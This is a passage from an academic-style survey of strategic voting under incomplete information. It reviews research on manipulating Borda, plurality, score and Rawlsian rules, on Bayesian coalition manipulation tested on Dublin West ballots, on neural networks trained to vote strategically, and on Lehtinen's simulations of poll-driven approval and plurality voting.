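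Conitzer and colleagues find that when voters have no poll, the Borda count and every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner are immune to dominating manipulations. So is any rule that gives fixed points for each place, once there are enough voters. With four options, twelve other voters are enough. Conitzer and colleagues also show that even nearly complete knowledge of the other ballots may be of little practical use. Under the Borda count, deciding whether a dominating manipulation exists is NP-hard even if the voter is unsure of at most four pairwise comparisons on each ballot. This means that no known method is fast in every case. The problem is easy for plurality and negative voting. NP-hardness is a weak barrier, since a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy in most cases, and most common rules are easy for a single voter with full information to manipulate.

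All these results assume a fixed order for breaking ties. *Manipulation of positional social choice correspondences under incomplete information* (Berzi, Bubboloni and Gori, 2025) instead treats tied options as joint winners. Borda, plurality and negative voting then behave quite differently, and whether voters can manipulate each rule depends heavily on the numbers of voters and options.

If the pollster repeats the poll and voters adjust their ballots one at a time, a vaguer poll also helps the winner settle. Endriss and colleagues prove that when voters learn only the front-runner, the Copeland and ranked maximin rules always reach a lasting winner, however voters choose among their safe manipulations. Rules that give points for places do too, provided voters change their ballots as little as possible. Otherwise, the process can cycle, as it does in an example with three voters and a rule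 that gives 3, 2 and 0 points. Ballots may keep changing even after the winner has settled. A voter whose last choice is far ahead may swap their first and second choices forever, not knowing that this can't change the result.

### Why counting incentives misleads

A rule is "open" if even one election allows a dominating manipulation, however rare such elections are. In *Does Incomplete Information Reduce Manipulability?*, Veselova (2016) calculates the share of all possible elections in which at least one voter has such a manipulation. She covers three options and up to 15 voters, with every ranking equally likely.

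For plurality, Borda and several other rules, the share is highest when the poll names only the winner, although one would expect voters who know less to manipulate less. Veselova proves that for plurality the share approaches 100% as the electorate grows. With full information it is far lower. Veselova and Karabekyan, in *Simultaneous manipulation under incomplete information*, find that it never exceeds 40% for any of 12 rules with three options and up to 20 voters.

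According to the proof, the figure is 100% because under plurality a voter who ranks the winner last can switch to their second choice without risk. One such voter is enough for the election to count as manipulable. If 6 of 15 voters name the winner as their favourite, each of the other nine is equally likely to rank the winner second or last, so the chance that nobody ranks it last is one in 512.

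Such a voter has an incentive to switch only in the sense that switching can't hurt them. The switch works if their second choice is one vote short, which the poll doesn't rule out. With three equally popular options and n voters, the chance of this is roughly 0.73 divided by the square root of n, or 7% for 100 voters and 0.7% for 10,000. A voter who knew the exact scores would usually see that switching was pointless and would no longer count as having an incentive.

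Veselova therefore proposes two other measures. One counts only elections in which a manipulation succeeds. For plurality, this share is the same whether voters know only the winner or every ballot, so knowing only the winner leads to more failed attempts but no more successful ones. The other measure weights each incentive by its probability of success and takes the largest result in each election. For plurality with a front-runner poll, this measure falls to 0 as the electorate grows, while the original share rises to 1. With about ten voters, the two already differ by more than 0.75.

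The weighted measure is the better guide to behaviour, since people are unlikely to put effort into a ballot that almost never matters. But it needs a probability for every election in the information set, and Veselova assumes that all of them are equally likely. Real voters have better grounds for judging which races are close.

Veselova and Karabekyan drop another assumption, that everyone else votes sincerely. Their voters realise that others with an incentive to manipulate may do so too, and they don't manipulate if this could make it backfire. A switch that is harmless when one person makes it can elect the wrong option when hundreds do. For any given number of options, once the electorate is large enough, a poll that names a single winner gives no one a dominating manipulation under any rule that awards points by rank, so the 100% for plurality falls to 0%.

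### Between a set and a probability

A dominating manipulation must do at least as well as a sincere ballot in every election in the set, even the implausible ones, while an expected utility requires an exact probability for each election. Surugue and Destercke (2026), in *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty*, propose an approach between these two for plurality. The voter assigns weights to sets of possible results without dividing each weight among the results in its set. If a poll of 30 people gives three candidates 10, 9 and 11 votes, a voter might put a weight of 0.5 on results very close to these numbers, 0.3 on a wider range and 0.2 on an even wider range.

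The same idea applies to voter 1 under score voting. Suppose voter 1 puts a weight of 0.4 on the original profile, 0.3 on the variant, and 0.3 on "one or the other". By giving a 1 to A alone, voter 1 gains 0.4 in the original profile, where A replaces B, and loses 0.4 in the variant, where C replaces B. The expected gain is −0.08 if the undecided 0.3 all goes to the variant and 0.16 if it all goes to the original.

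Surugue and Destercke compare several ways to decide from such a range:

- A pessimist switches only if the lower figure is not negative and the upper one is positive, so voter 1 stays sincere. If all the weight lies on one set, this is exactly the test for a dominating manipulation.
- A voter who splits undecided weight evenly gets a gain of 0.04 and switches.
- A voter who mixes the two figures switches if the lower one gets no more than two thirds of the weight.

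Two voters with the same poll and the same preferences can therefore reasonably cast different ballots. Surugue and Destercke also extend some earlier results on when repeated polls stop changing to cover their model.

### Voters who look only at the best and worst case

Checking a ballot against every election in the set is hard. In 2020, the economists Troyan and Morrill suggested that people without information instead compare the best and worst results that each ballot could bring. A manipulation is obvious if its best case is better than the sincere ballot's best case, or if its worst case is better than the sincere ballot's worst case. A rule is not obviously manipulable if no voter has an obvious manipulation.

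Aziz and Lam (2021), in *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules*, find that most common rules are not obviously manipulable with three or more voters. These include plurality, the Borda count and every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner. Their main lemma shows that a rule can be obviously manipulable only if some voter can veto an option, making it impossible to elect. Otherwise, every option remains possible whatever ballot a voter casts, so the voter's best and worst cases never change.

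Under k-approval, obvious manipulations exist when there are n voters, m options and n ≤ (m − 2)/(m − k). Suppose three committee members choose among ten candidates, each rejects one, and ties go to the oldest. At least seven candidates escape rejection, and the oldest of these wins. If a member likes the youngest candidate least and the oldest second least, a sincere ballot rejects the youngest and risks electing the oldest. Rejecting the oldest removes that risk, and the youngest still cannot win because the youngest loses every tie. Such manipulations are common when options outnumber voters. With three voters rejecting one option each, 61% of preference orders allow an obvious manipulation when there are 21 options, and 65% when there are 30.

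Ikeda (2026), in *Worst-case Strategy-proofness*, argues that a test the Borda count passes is too weak, since experts have long considered Borda easy to manipulate. Ikeda also argues that people do have polls and can foresee the result they fear. Ikeda's test takes a combination of other voters' ballots that gives the voter the worst result a sincere ballot can bring, and checks whether a false ballot would do better against those same ballots. Plurality fails, except in a two-voter dictatorship, because a voter whose last choice is about to win can vote for their second choice instead of their favourite. Borda fails for a similar reason.

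Negative voting with m options passes if and only if there are at least 2m − 1 voters, which is nine voters for five options. With that many voters, a voter's last choice can win even after the voter has used their only vote against it. No other rule that awards points by rank and uses a fixed tie-break passes when there are at least as many voters as options.

Hartman and colleagues reach the opposite result by counting the ballots a voter must know. By that count, negative voting is the easiest of these rules to manipulate safely, since a voter needs to know only about n/m other ballots. Both results are correct. Negative voting resists manipulation by voters who are about to get their worst result, since they can do no more to prevent it, but not by voters who know that their worst result is already out of reach and that their vote against it is wasted.

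*Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (Yoshimura, 2026) examines how many ballots a voter must know to manipulate safely when each voter names a single option. If the rule treats voters alike, elects an option that everyone names, and never drops a winner because it gained a vote, knowing about half the ballots is enough for a safe manipulation in some election. No such rule can require more, and rules that always elect an option named by a majority require about that many.

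Yoshimura also shows that a rule can be easy to manipulate even if the chance to do so is rare. Suppose a group of friends goes to its usual restaurant unless everyone names the same other one. Among rules of this type that treat voters alike and leave every option possible, this one allows manipulation in the fewest elections. Yet knowing one other ballot is enough to manipulate it. If you learn that one friend will name the Thai place, your own favourite cannot win, so you can name the Thai place too if you prefer it to the usual restaurant. At worst, you still end up at the usual one.

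This rule also has no obvious manipulation, but Yoshimura gives a rule for three voters that does. Option b wins if anyone names it, a wins if nobody names b and at least two voters name a, and otherwise c wins. No manipulation is safe until the voter knows both other ballots, which is the most resistance one could hope for. But a voter who prefers a to b and b to c has an obvious manipulation, which is to name b. Naming a might lead to c, while naming b guarantees b. This manipulation isn't safe because the voter gives up a chance of a.

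### Obvious manipulation by groups

A single voter in a large electorate rarely has an obvious manipulation, because one ballot rules out few results. In *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026) study groups of voters who coordinate, knowing each other's preferences but nothing about outsiders. A group's joint false ballot is an obvious manipulation if every member prefers all its possible results to some possible result of voting sincerely, or if it makes possible a result that every member prefers to all possible results of voting sincerely.

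Very few voting rules are immune to manipulation by voters who know only a poll. When each voter names one option and there are at least three options, only dictatorships are immune. Rules that always elect a majority's first choice can be manipulated whenever there are at least three voters and three options, except with four voters and three options, where the Borda count is immune.

The main argument uses an old paradox of majority voting. The voters form three groups with preferences abc, bca and cab, and any two groups make up a majority. If a wins, the second and third groups both prefer c and can force it. If b wins, the first and third groups can force a, and if c wins, the first and second can force b. So whoever wins, some majority knows it can replace the winner with a candidate all its members prefer, even without knowing anyone else's ballot. The argument fails with four voters,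 because one group has two members and the other two groups make up only half the electorate.

Groups smaller than half the electorate have no obvious manipulation under these rules. With an odd number of voters, the smallest group that has one is a bare majority. It is debatable whether this is alarming, since majorities are supposed to get their way, and the result partly restates that no choice can satisfy every majority at once.

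### The Rawlsian rule passes the tests it should fail

These tests are for ranked ballots, but they also apply to graded ones. For score voting with three voters, the results match the earlier sections. Whatever grades voter 1 gives, the other two can elect any option by both giving it a 1 and the rest a 0. No voter therefore has a veto, so the rule is not obviously manipulable.

Score voting fails Ikeda's test. If voters 2 and 3 both give D a 1, B 0.6 and the rest 0, sincere voting elects D by 2 to 1.8, and voter 1 can elect B by raising B's score from 0.6 to 1. Score voting also fails the group test, because any two of the three voters can force any option and the circular argument applies. Knowing one other ballot is enough for a safe manipulation. If voter 1 knows only voter 2's sincere ballot, A already has 1.3 points and D can get at most 1, so D cannot win. Lowering C to 0 can then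 only replace C with A or B, which voter 1 prefers.

Voters can manipulate the Rawlsian rule without a poll. As the section on that rule showed, a ballot of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0 is never worse for voter 1 than the sincere one and sometimes better, whatever the other ballots contain. This is the worst possible failure by the standard of Conitzer and colleagues. But the rule passes all three of the other tests if a random draw settles ties and voters count every option that might be drawn as a possible result.

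| | Score voting | Rawlsian rule, ties drawn by lot |
|---|---|---|
| No dominating manipulation without a poll | Pass | Fail |
| Not obviously manipulable | Pass | Pass |
| Worst-case strategy-proof | Fail | Pass |
| No obvious manipulation by groups | Fail | Pass |
| Other ballots one must know to manipulate safely | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Any outsider can make any option a possible winner by giving it a 1 and everything else a 0. Either that option wins outright, or somebody else has given it a 0 and all four options go into the draw. So no ballot, from one voter or from a group that leaves out at least one voter, changes the range of possible results. All the voters together have no obvious manipulation either, because an option that everyone preferred to the winner would have had a higher lowest grade. The rule also passes Ikeda's test, because a sincere voter's last choice can be drawn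 only if the others have already given a 0 to everything else, and then no other ballot from that voter would improve the result.

Voter 1's exaggeration helps in cases between the best and the worst, where it changes the winner from B to A or from C to B, so comparing only the best and worst cases misses the gain. The Rawlsian rule is a counterexample to Aziz and Lam's remark that their requirement is stronger than immunity to dominating manipulation without information, and this counterexample doesn't depend on the draw. The same can happen under a rule that, depending on the other ballots, elects the option a voter ranks first, third or last, but never the one ranked second. Swapping second and third place on the ballot then never hurts the voter and sometimes helps, but leaves the best and worst cases unchanged.

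The pass also depends on how ties are broken. If ties always go to A, a voter can guarantee that A wins by giving A a 1 and every other option a 0, because no other option can then score above 0. This is an obvious manipulation. Aziz and Lam acknowledge that the failures they found among ranked rules likewise depend on a fixed tie-break.

Even with a draw, the verdict changes if voter 1 values the draw at its average of 0.45. A sincere ballot's worst case is then C, worth 0.2, while the crude ballot's is the draw. The crude ballot therefore becomes an obvious manipulation, although in the variant it would replace B, worth 0.6, with the draw. The ballot of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0 avoids that risk, but its worst case is still C, so it isn't an obvious manipulation.

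"Not obviously manipulable" is therefore a claim about how people reason. It implies that voters who consider only the best and worst possible outcomes will vote honestly, but gives little indication of how much they could gain from a false ballot. The prediction of honesty is doubtful for a Rawlsian ballot, because voters can easily see that low marks for rivals cannot hurt their favourite.

Conitzer and colleagues conclude that limiting what voters know about each other's ballots is a promising way to prevent strategic voting. This is partly true for score voting. Without a poll, any false ballot risks a worse result for a voter who uses the full scale, but a voter willing to take that risk for a better result on average will still exaggerate. Under the Rawlsian rule, limiting information does little, because voters need to know almost nothing about other ballots to vote strategically.

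## Manipulators who learn about others from data

A voter who wants to maximise expected utility needs a probability for each way the others might vote. A poll doesn't supply these probabilities, but *Bayesian Vote Manipulation*, by Tyler Lu, Pingzhong Tang, Ariel Procaccia and Craig Boutilier, shows how to estimate them from data. A coalition of manipulators collects a sample of ballots, fits a statistical model to it, uses the model to generate hundreds of plausible elections, and searches for the false ballots that would win the coalition most of them.

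The coalition wants one option to win and doesn't care which other option wins if it loses. Everybody else votes sincerely. The method can handle many voting rules, but Lu and colleagues work out the details for rules that give points for each place in a ranking, and they test it on the Borda count.

### Choosing ballots to fit sampled elections

Every manipulator should rank the target first. The rest of the ballot is harder to decide, because a Borda ballot also gives points to the target's rivals, and a coalition that concentrates those points on one rival may elect that rival.

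Suppose two manipulators want W to beat X, Y and Z in an election with 20 sincere voters. Together they give W 6 points and must split another 6 among the rivals, with at most 4 for any one rival. They draw six elections from their model and record how many points each rival is ahead of W on the sincere ballots. W loses ties.

| Sampled election | X | Y | Z | W wins if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | +1 | −2 | X gets nothing |
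| 2 | +4 | +3 | −3 | X gets at most 1 and Y at most 2 |
| 3 | +2 | +4 | −2 | X gets at most 3 and Y at most 1 |
| 4 | +7 | 0 | −3 | never |
| 5 | −1 | +1 | 0 | always |
| 6 | +3 | +4 | −3 | X gets at most 2 and Y at most 1 |

The coalition's choice makes no difference in elections 4 and 5. Giving X nothing and Y 1 point would win the other four, but it would leave 5 points for Z, who can take only 4. If X gets nothing and Y gets 2, W wins elections 1 and 2. If X and Y get 1 each, W wins elections 2, 3 and 6, which is the best the coalition can do. The two manipulators therefore vote W, Z, X, Y and W, Z, Y, X. W also wins election 5, so the coalition wins four of the six samples and estimates its chance of success at two thirds.

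Larger problems need an integer program, a standard optimisation method for problems whose unknowns are whole numbers.

1. The unknowns form a table of how many manipulators put each option in each place. Every row and column must add up to the size of the coalition.
2. Each sampled election gets a variable that can be 1 only if the table puts the target strictly ahead of every rival, and is otherwise 0.
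3. The solver looks for the table that makes the sum of these variables as large as possible.
4. The coalition turns the table back into ballots, one at a time. Any table with the right row and column sums allows this.

The problem is NP-hard even for a coalition that knows every sincere ballot, but in the Dublin experiment below the solver took about half a minute on average with 100 sincere voters and well under a second with 200 or more.

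The coalition must sample enough elections to avoid choosing ballots that do well in the sample only by luck. Lu and colleagues show that the number of elections needed grows with the size of the coalition and the number of options, because when there are more strategies to choose from, one is more likely to do well by luck. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many sampled elections.

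The coalition needs no samples if all rankings are equally likely, because no rival then stands out. Lu and colleagues prove that in this case, under k-approval, the coalition should approve its target and spread its remaining approvals as evenly as possible over the rivals.

### Ten manipulators in Dublin West

Lu and colleagues tested the method on ballots from the Dublin West constituency in the 2002 Irish election. Nine candidates stood, and 3,800 of the 29,989 ballots ranked all of them. They modelled the ballots with a mixture of three Mallows models, each of which scatters ballots around a reference ranking. They fitted this mixture to 3,000 random ballots to simulate a coalition that had surveyed voters intensively.

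Ten manipulators chose their ballots using 500 elections sampled from the model. To test these ballots on real votes, the researchers drew 1,000 random electorates from the complete Dublin rankings for each size from 100 to 1,000 sincere voters, and counted the votes with the Borda rule.

The coalition had a high chance of success if its target was one of the two candidates with the best average rank in the model. It had a much lower chance with the fifth candidate and almost none with lower-ranked candidates. Its chance of success fell gradually as the electorate grew. The model's forecasts were reasonably accurate.

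The sincere voters' loss, measured as a share of the sincere winner's Borda score, never averaged much more than 3%. It was highest with 100 sincere voters, when nearly one voter in ten was a manipulator and the coalition backed the second candidate. It was lower when the coalition backed the strongest candidate, who often wins without help.

The test's complete rankings come from the 13% of voters who ranked all nine candidates, and they may not vote like the rest. Irish voters also cast these ballots under the single transferable vote, so the ballots are only a stand-in for sincere Borda ballots.

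Lu and colleagues give exact figures for artificial electorates with six options, ten manipulators and sincere ballots drawn from a single Mallows model, where a lower φ means more agreement. Each cell gives the chance of a successful manipulation and the average loss.

| Sincere ballots | Coalition's target | 100 voters | 200 voters | 400 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0.6 | Second in the reference ranking | 46%, loss 3.2% | 6%, loss 0.2% | 0%, no loss |
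| φ = 0.8 | First | 19%, loss 0.6% | 9%, loss 0.2% | 3%, loss 0.02% |
| φ = 0.8 | Second | 68%, loss 4.0% | 41%, loss 1.4% | 13%, loss 0.25% |
| φ = 1 | Any | 46%, loss 1.9% | 34%, loss 0.7% | 21%, loss 0.25% |

The averages include the elections in which the coalition fails and nobody loses anything. In the worst case, the success rate is 68% and the average loss is 4%, so the loss from a successful manipulation is about 6%. Losses also look smaller as percentages of a Borda score, because even bad options collect many points. With φ = 0.8, the option at the bottom of the reference ranking still gets about 60% as many points as the one at the top. Electing the worst option would therefore mean a loss of about 40%, and 6% is about a seventh of that.

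With random ballots (φ = 1), the success rate roughly halves when the electorate quadruples. This agrees with a theorem by the computer scientist Lirong Xia, as reported in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026). Under many standard rules, the chance that up to B manipulators can change the result among n random ballots is proportional to B/√n until it levels off. Each success also causes a smaller loss, because the gap that ten ballots can close is only a quarter as large relative to the winner's score. Together, these two effects should reduce the average loss by a factor of eight, from 1.9% to 0.24%, and the measured loss is 0.25%.

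The manipulators' success falls faster when the sincere voters agree more, because the gap between the first and second options then grows in proportion to the electorate, while the ten manipulators always have the same number of points to hand out.

### Why a near-winner is nearly as good

Lu and colleagues explain the small losses by noting that a coalition is most likely to succeed with an option that was already close to winning. Under a rule that adds up points, sincere voters give such an option nearly as many points as the winner, so the manipulations that are likely to work do little damage.

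The formal version extends the bound on a single manipulator under score voting. Let first place be worth s₁ points, second place s₂ and last place 0, and let V be the sincere winner. If c manipulators get W elected, they have added at most c × s₁ points to W's lead over V. V's lead among the sincere voters was therefore smaller than that. If a third option wins instead, the manipulators ranked it second at best, so V's lead over it was at most c × s₂. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

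expected loss < c × (s₁ × P(W replaces V) + s₂ × P(a third option replaces V)).

In Dublin, ten manipulators could add 80 points to their target's lead. With 100 sincere voters, the average candidate has 400 points and the winner has at least as many, so the loss from a successful manipulation is at most 20% of the winner's score. With 1,000 voters, the bound is 2%. Actual losses are well below the bound. In the artificial electorate with the 4% loss, the first term of the bound alone is about 11%. But Lu and colleagues prove that no smaller bound holds for every points system and every electorate.

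Spreading points evenly among the rivals lowers the limit on the sincere voters' loss. Under 3-approval with six options, ten manipulators who spread their spare approvals evenly give W 10 approvals and each rival 4. W can then overtake a rival who is at most 5 approvals ahead, so the sincere voters lose at most 5 approvals instead of 10.

### Where the argument fails

The argument measures the loss by the same Borda score that the rule maximises, but options with similar Borda scores can differ greatly in utility. Suppose 51 sincere voters have utilities of 1, 0.1 and 0 for X, Y and Z, and 49 have 0.9, 1 and 0. X wins the Borda count by 151 points to 149. Two manipulators who rank Y first and X last can elect Y. The sincere voters' Borda score for the winner falls by about 1%, but their total utility falls by 43%, from 95.1 to 54.1.

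Lu and colleagues defend the Borda score as a stand-in for the sum of utilities, citing earlier work that shows it tracks that sum well when utilities come from particular distributions. The defence works if how strongly people feel is unrelated to which side they are on, because the errors then mostly cancel out. In the example, everyone who prefers X to Y cares a great deal and everyone who prefers Y hardly cares, and rankings don't record this difference. Under score voting, if everyone outside the coalition grades sincerely, the points are the utilities, so the bound applies to welfare itself.

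They add that their framework works with any measure of welfare, though their experiments use only the Borda score. They also accept that the probability of manipulation is the only sensible measure if all that matters is whether the right candidate wins. For someone who thinks of a political election this way, the relevant figure is the 68% rather than the 4%.

The argument doesn't apply to the worst-off voter either. In the example, the lowest utility among the sincere voters falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Even the score that the Rawlsian rule maximises can fall this far. The bound depends on each ballot changing the gap between two options by a limited amount. Under the Rawlsian rule, one low grade can erase any lead, so the loss can approach the whole scale.

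A high chance of success also no longer implies a small loss. On a fine scale, a manipulator under the Rawlsian rule can elect any target that no sincere voter has graded 0. If each sincere voter has a 1% chance of giving it a 0, the manipulation works 90% of the time with ten sincere voters and 37% with 100. These chances are the same whether the target's lowest grade would otherwise be 0.9 or 0.01. A coalition with a good statistical model would learn how likely it was to win, but could not infer from this how much harm it would do.

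### Neural networks that learn to manipulate

Lu and colleagues first modelled the electorate and then calculated the best ballots. *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024) instead trains neural networks on many simulated elections, without an explicit model of the electorate. In training, each network receives one voter's utilities, partial information about everyone's preferences, and the rankings that would have been best for that voter. It learns to pick a ranking from the utilities and partial information alone, choosing among 720 rankings when there are six candidates.

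They trained more than 100,000 networks of 26 sizes, for elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network had one of six kinds of information about the sincere preferences:

- the number of first places for each candidate
- only the order of the candidates by first places
- the winner of each head-to-head contest
- the margin of victory in each contest
- the order of the margins by size, without the numbers
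- the winner or winners under the rule in use.

The networks voted strategically under eight ranked rules. Three are plurality, the Borda count and instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places. The other five always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one. Minimax is the ranked maximin rule from the previous section. Black's rule uses the Borda count when there is no Condorcet winner, while Nanson's rule repeatedly eliminates every candidate with a below-average Borda score. Split Cycle discards the weakest victory in each majority cycle and elects whoever is then unbeaten, and Stable Voting refines Split Cycle to produce fewer ties.

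Holliday and colleagues define a network's gain as the voter's utility from its ballot minus the utility from a sincere ballot, divided by the difference in utility between the voter's best and worst candidates. In the running example, electing A instead of B would give voter 1 a gain of 0.4. They average the gain over thousands of elections, including those in which the false ballot backfires, and compare it with the gain of an ideal manipulator who knows every ballot.

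Knowing who wins each head-to-head contest was enough for manipulators to gain from strategic voting under all eight rules when voters' utilities were random or followed a Mallows model. Knowing the margins as well added little, except under Borda and Black's rule. First-place counts were much less useful. With six candidates, they helped under plurality but under almost no other rule, and for plurality, knowing the order of the candidates was about as good as knowing the counts.

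The Borda count was highly manipulable, and even small networks learned to exploit it. Minimax and Split Cycle were the most resistant overall. In simulations that placed voters and candidates on a two-dimensional map, even the best networks did not gain by manipulating Minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson. Minimax and Borda are both open to safe manipulation with any of the polls in the previous section, but a partly informed voter can gain much more on average under Borda.

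The networks had difficulty manipulating instant runoff, although an ideal manipulator gains more against it than against some of the other rules. A voter with only partial information has trouble telling which elections can be manipulated, even though many ballots work in those elections. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues calculate that in five-voter elections where instant runoff can be manipulated, a ballot chosen at random succeeds 30% of the time, the highest rate among their five rules. Networks that knew only the sincere winner still achieved 30% to 40% of the ideal gain against instant runoff, but they gained nothing or almost nothing from the same information against Minimax and Split Cycle.

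Durand also finds that instant runoff is hard to manipulate, even for coalitions of any size that know every ballot. In his model, a share θ of voters have the same ranking and the rest vote at random. Under plurality, the first group's favourite gets θ + (1 − θ)/m of the votes, where m is the number of candidates. Half of the random voters prefer any given rival to this favourite, and if they all vote for the rival, it gets (1 − θ)/2. In a large electorate, they succeed if θ is below (m − 2)/(3m − 2), which is 20% for four candidates. Under instant runoff, every coalition fails in a large enough electorate if θ is above 0. The model also correctly orders most ranked rules by how vulnerable they are in data from Netflix and from the electoral reform group FairVote.

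The ideal manipulator's average gain rises with the number of candidates, but the networks' share of that gain falls. This shortfall has two causes that the experiment can't separate. Some elections look the same on partial information but call for different ballots, which no learner could overcome, and a network may also fail to make the best use of the information it has. The results are therefore stronger evidence that Borda is easy to exploit than that Minimax is safe. The networks also had the advantage of training on elections from the same model used to test them, whereas Lu's coalition faced real ballots.

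### Learning with graded ballots, and when everyone learns

Holliday and colleagues use ranked ballots, and they leave open how much the learned manipulations harm society and what happens when all voters learn. *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (Li, Shah and Giusti, 2026) uses graded ballots and trains two networks. The first, trained to maximize the sum, product or minimum of voters' true utilities, uses the grades to give each candidate a probability of winning. The second rewrites the ballots of about 20% of the voters to raise each of those voters' own expected utility.

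Li and colleagues first trained the election network on honest ballots, then let the strategic voters learn against it. Welfare fell on all three measures, and the strategic voters gained even when each knew only their own utilities. Earlier sections predict this gain against sincere opponents, because an uninformed voter gains on average by exaggerating under score voting and can exaggerate safely under the Rawlsian rule.

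Training the two networks together recovered much of the loss, because the election network learned to allow for exaggeration. To test whether this improvement would last, Li and colleagues froze the improved election network and trained new manipulators against it. The network was robust in every setting where voters knew only their own utilities, and in six of nine settings where they knew everyone's. It was not robust when voters knew who would win if everyone were honest.

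That last result is odd, because someone who knows all the utilities and the rule can already work out the honest winner. The manipulators probably have to learn how the election network behaves, and being told the winner saves them much of that work. If so, the frozen rules resist manipulation partly because they are hard to predict, and they would resist it less as manipulators got better at learning.

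Bürgermeister, Dong and Lewicki (2026) let every voter learn in *Strategic Behavior, Fairness, and Social Optimality in Multi-Winner Elections under Uncertainty*. Up to 40 voters use approval ballots to choose a committee from up to 20 candidates, under rules meant to give different groups of voters a fair share of the seats. Voters with full information often learned not to approve their own favourite in elections built to allow this. Leaving out the favourite makes sense when that candidate will win anyway, because such rules give less weight to voters who already have a representative.

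Voters who knew only their own preferences and the general pattern of everyone else's settled on a simpler strategy of approving only their top few candidates. No voter could gain much by voting differently, but voters usually approved too few candidates for the good of the group. Across 576 simulated elections, requiring each voter to approve at least 40% as many candidates as there were seats raised total utility in about half and lowered it in 3%.

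## Elections in which every voter acts on a noisy poll

Most voters have only a rough idea of who is ahead. When they all act on it, strategic votes from different camps may cancel each other out. *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting* (Lehtinen 2008) simulates such electorates and finds that strategic voting often helps the candidate with the highest total utility to win.

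### Reading the poll

Each simulated election has 2,001 voters and three candidates, X, Y and Z. Each voter is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, with utilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. Every voter then sees a private estimate of each candidate's support, with an error whose standard deviation is between 0.1 and 1.3 percentage points. A real poll of 1,000 people is less accurate, but these elections are very close. Chance moves a candidate's true support by only about 1 point, so the largest errors are as big as the real differences between candidates.

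Voters use the report to judge which ties are likely. They picture a bell curve around each candidate's reported support, with a width σ that depends on how much they trust the report. The relative chance of a tie for first place between two candidates is the overlap between the leader's curve and the curve of whichever of the two is further behind:

p = 2 × Φ(−gap / 2σ).

The gap is the difference in those two candidates' reported support, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Voters put these chances into the expected-gain formula from the section on score voting. Under approval voting they approve every candidate with a positive expected gain, and under plurality they vote for the candidate with the largest.

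Suppose the report gives the leader 34.5%, the runner-up 33.5% and the third candidate 32%, and σ is 0.9 points. The formula gives 0.58 for a tie between the top two and 0.17 for a tie between the third candidate and either of them. If a voter's favourite has a utility of 1 and their last choice 0, their second choice must be worth at least this much to get their vote:

| Voter's favourite | Voter's second choice | To approve it as well | To desert the favourite under plurality |
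|---|---|---|---|
| One of the top two | The other one | 0.78 | Never |
| One of the top two | The third candidate | 0.50 | Never |
| The third candidate | One of the top two | 0.22 | 0.55 |

A voter with no poll, whom Lehtinen calls sincere, approves every candidate whose value to them is above the average across all candidates. Here, the voter approves their second choice if it is worth more than 0.5 to them.

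These thresholds let the strength of people's preferences affect the result. Two supporters of the third candidate may rank the candidates the same way and read the same poll, but only the one who likes their second choice well enough will vote strategically for that candidate. The other hardly cares which front-runner wins and stays with their own favourite. A candidate whom many people like fairly well therefore gains many strategic votes and loses few, an effect Lehtinen calls counterbalancing.

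### Finding the broadly liked candidate

In some simulations, Lehtinen makes X a popular second choice and Y an unpopular one. In the strongest version, voters who rank X second give it a utility between 0.5 and 1, and voters who rank Y second give it a utility between 0 and 0.5. The rankings are as balanced as before, but X now has the highest total utility.

Sincere plurality ignores second choices, and all three candidates are equally likely to have the most first choices, so X wins only about one election in three. Under approval voting with a noisy poll of first choices, about 87% of the voters who rank X second approve it, compared with 50% for Z and 12% for Y. Each candidate is the favourite of about a third of the voters and the second choice of another third, so X gets about 62% approval, Z 50% and Y 37%. Without a poll, X would get 67%, Z 50% and Y 33%. Approval voting therefore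 elects X whether or not voters are strategic, and Lehtinen reports that it often elects the best candidate in close to 100% of elections.

Strategic voting improves plurality, but how much depends on what the poll reports. When the poll covers only first choices, many voters wrongly conclude that X cannot win, and even some of X's supporters desert X. X still gains more strategic votes than Y, but often not enough to win. Some strategic voters abandon their favourite for a candidate they value barely more than the worst one, which Lehtinen considers unrealistic. He points to the people who voted for Ralph Nader in the 2000 US presidential election even though only the two main candidates could win. Plurality does nearly as well as approval voting when voters instead get a noisy report of each candidate's total utility and desert their favourite only if their second choice is worth at least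 0.2 to them.

In the large electorate used in earlier sections, the winner depends on what the poll measures. A poll of first choices puts A at 36%, C and D at 32% each and B at 0%, so nobody switches to B and A wins under plurality. A poll of average grades puts B just ahead of A, so the supporters of C and D switch to B, and B wins with 64%. Strategic voters can elect a compromise candidate only if the poll shows that the candidate has a chance. In Lehtinen's elections every candidate has about a third of the first choices, so the poll never makes a compromise candidate look hopeless in this way.

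More informative polls can also lead to worse outcomes, because strategic votes reveal the strength of preferences only while voters are unsure which race matters. When Lehtinen replaces the first-choice poll under approval voting with a poll of sincere approvals, the best candidate wins less often. Voters now see that Y is out of the race, so Y's supporters all approve whichever of X and Z they prefer, however weakly, and supporters of X and Z stop approving each other's candidate. In the extreme case, this is a simple majority vote between X and Z, which ignores how strongly anyone feels. Laslier's leader rule for large electorates has the same effect, because it uses only the order of a voter's preferences.

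When voters trust the poll too much, with σ at 0.1 points, the program rounds all three chances of a tie to zero in 42% of elections. Voters then see no way to affect the result and approve only their favourite, so the outcome resembles sincere plurality. This is partly an artefact of how the program stores very small probabilities, and it disappears when σ is 0.5 points.

### Strategic voting under the Borda count

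Lehtinen (2007), in *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men*, uses a similar model with 201 voters. A Borda voter can lie in two ways, by burying the second choice or by putting it first to stop the last choice from winning.

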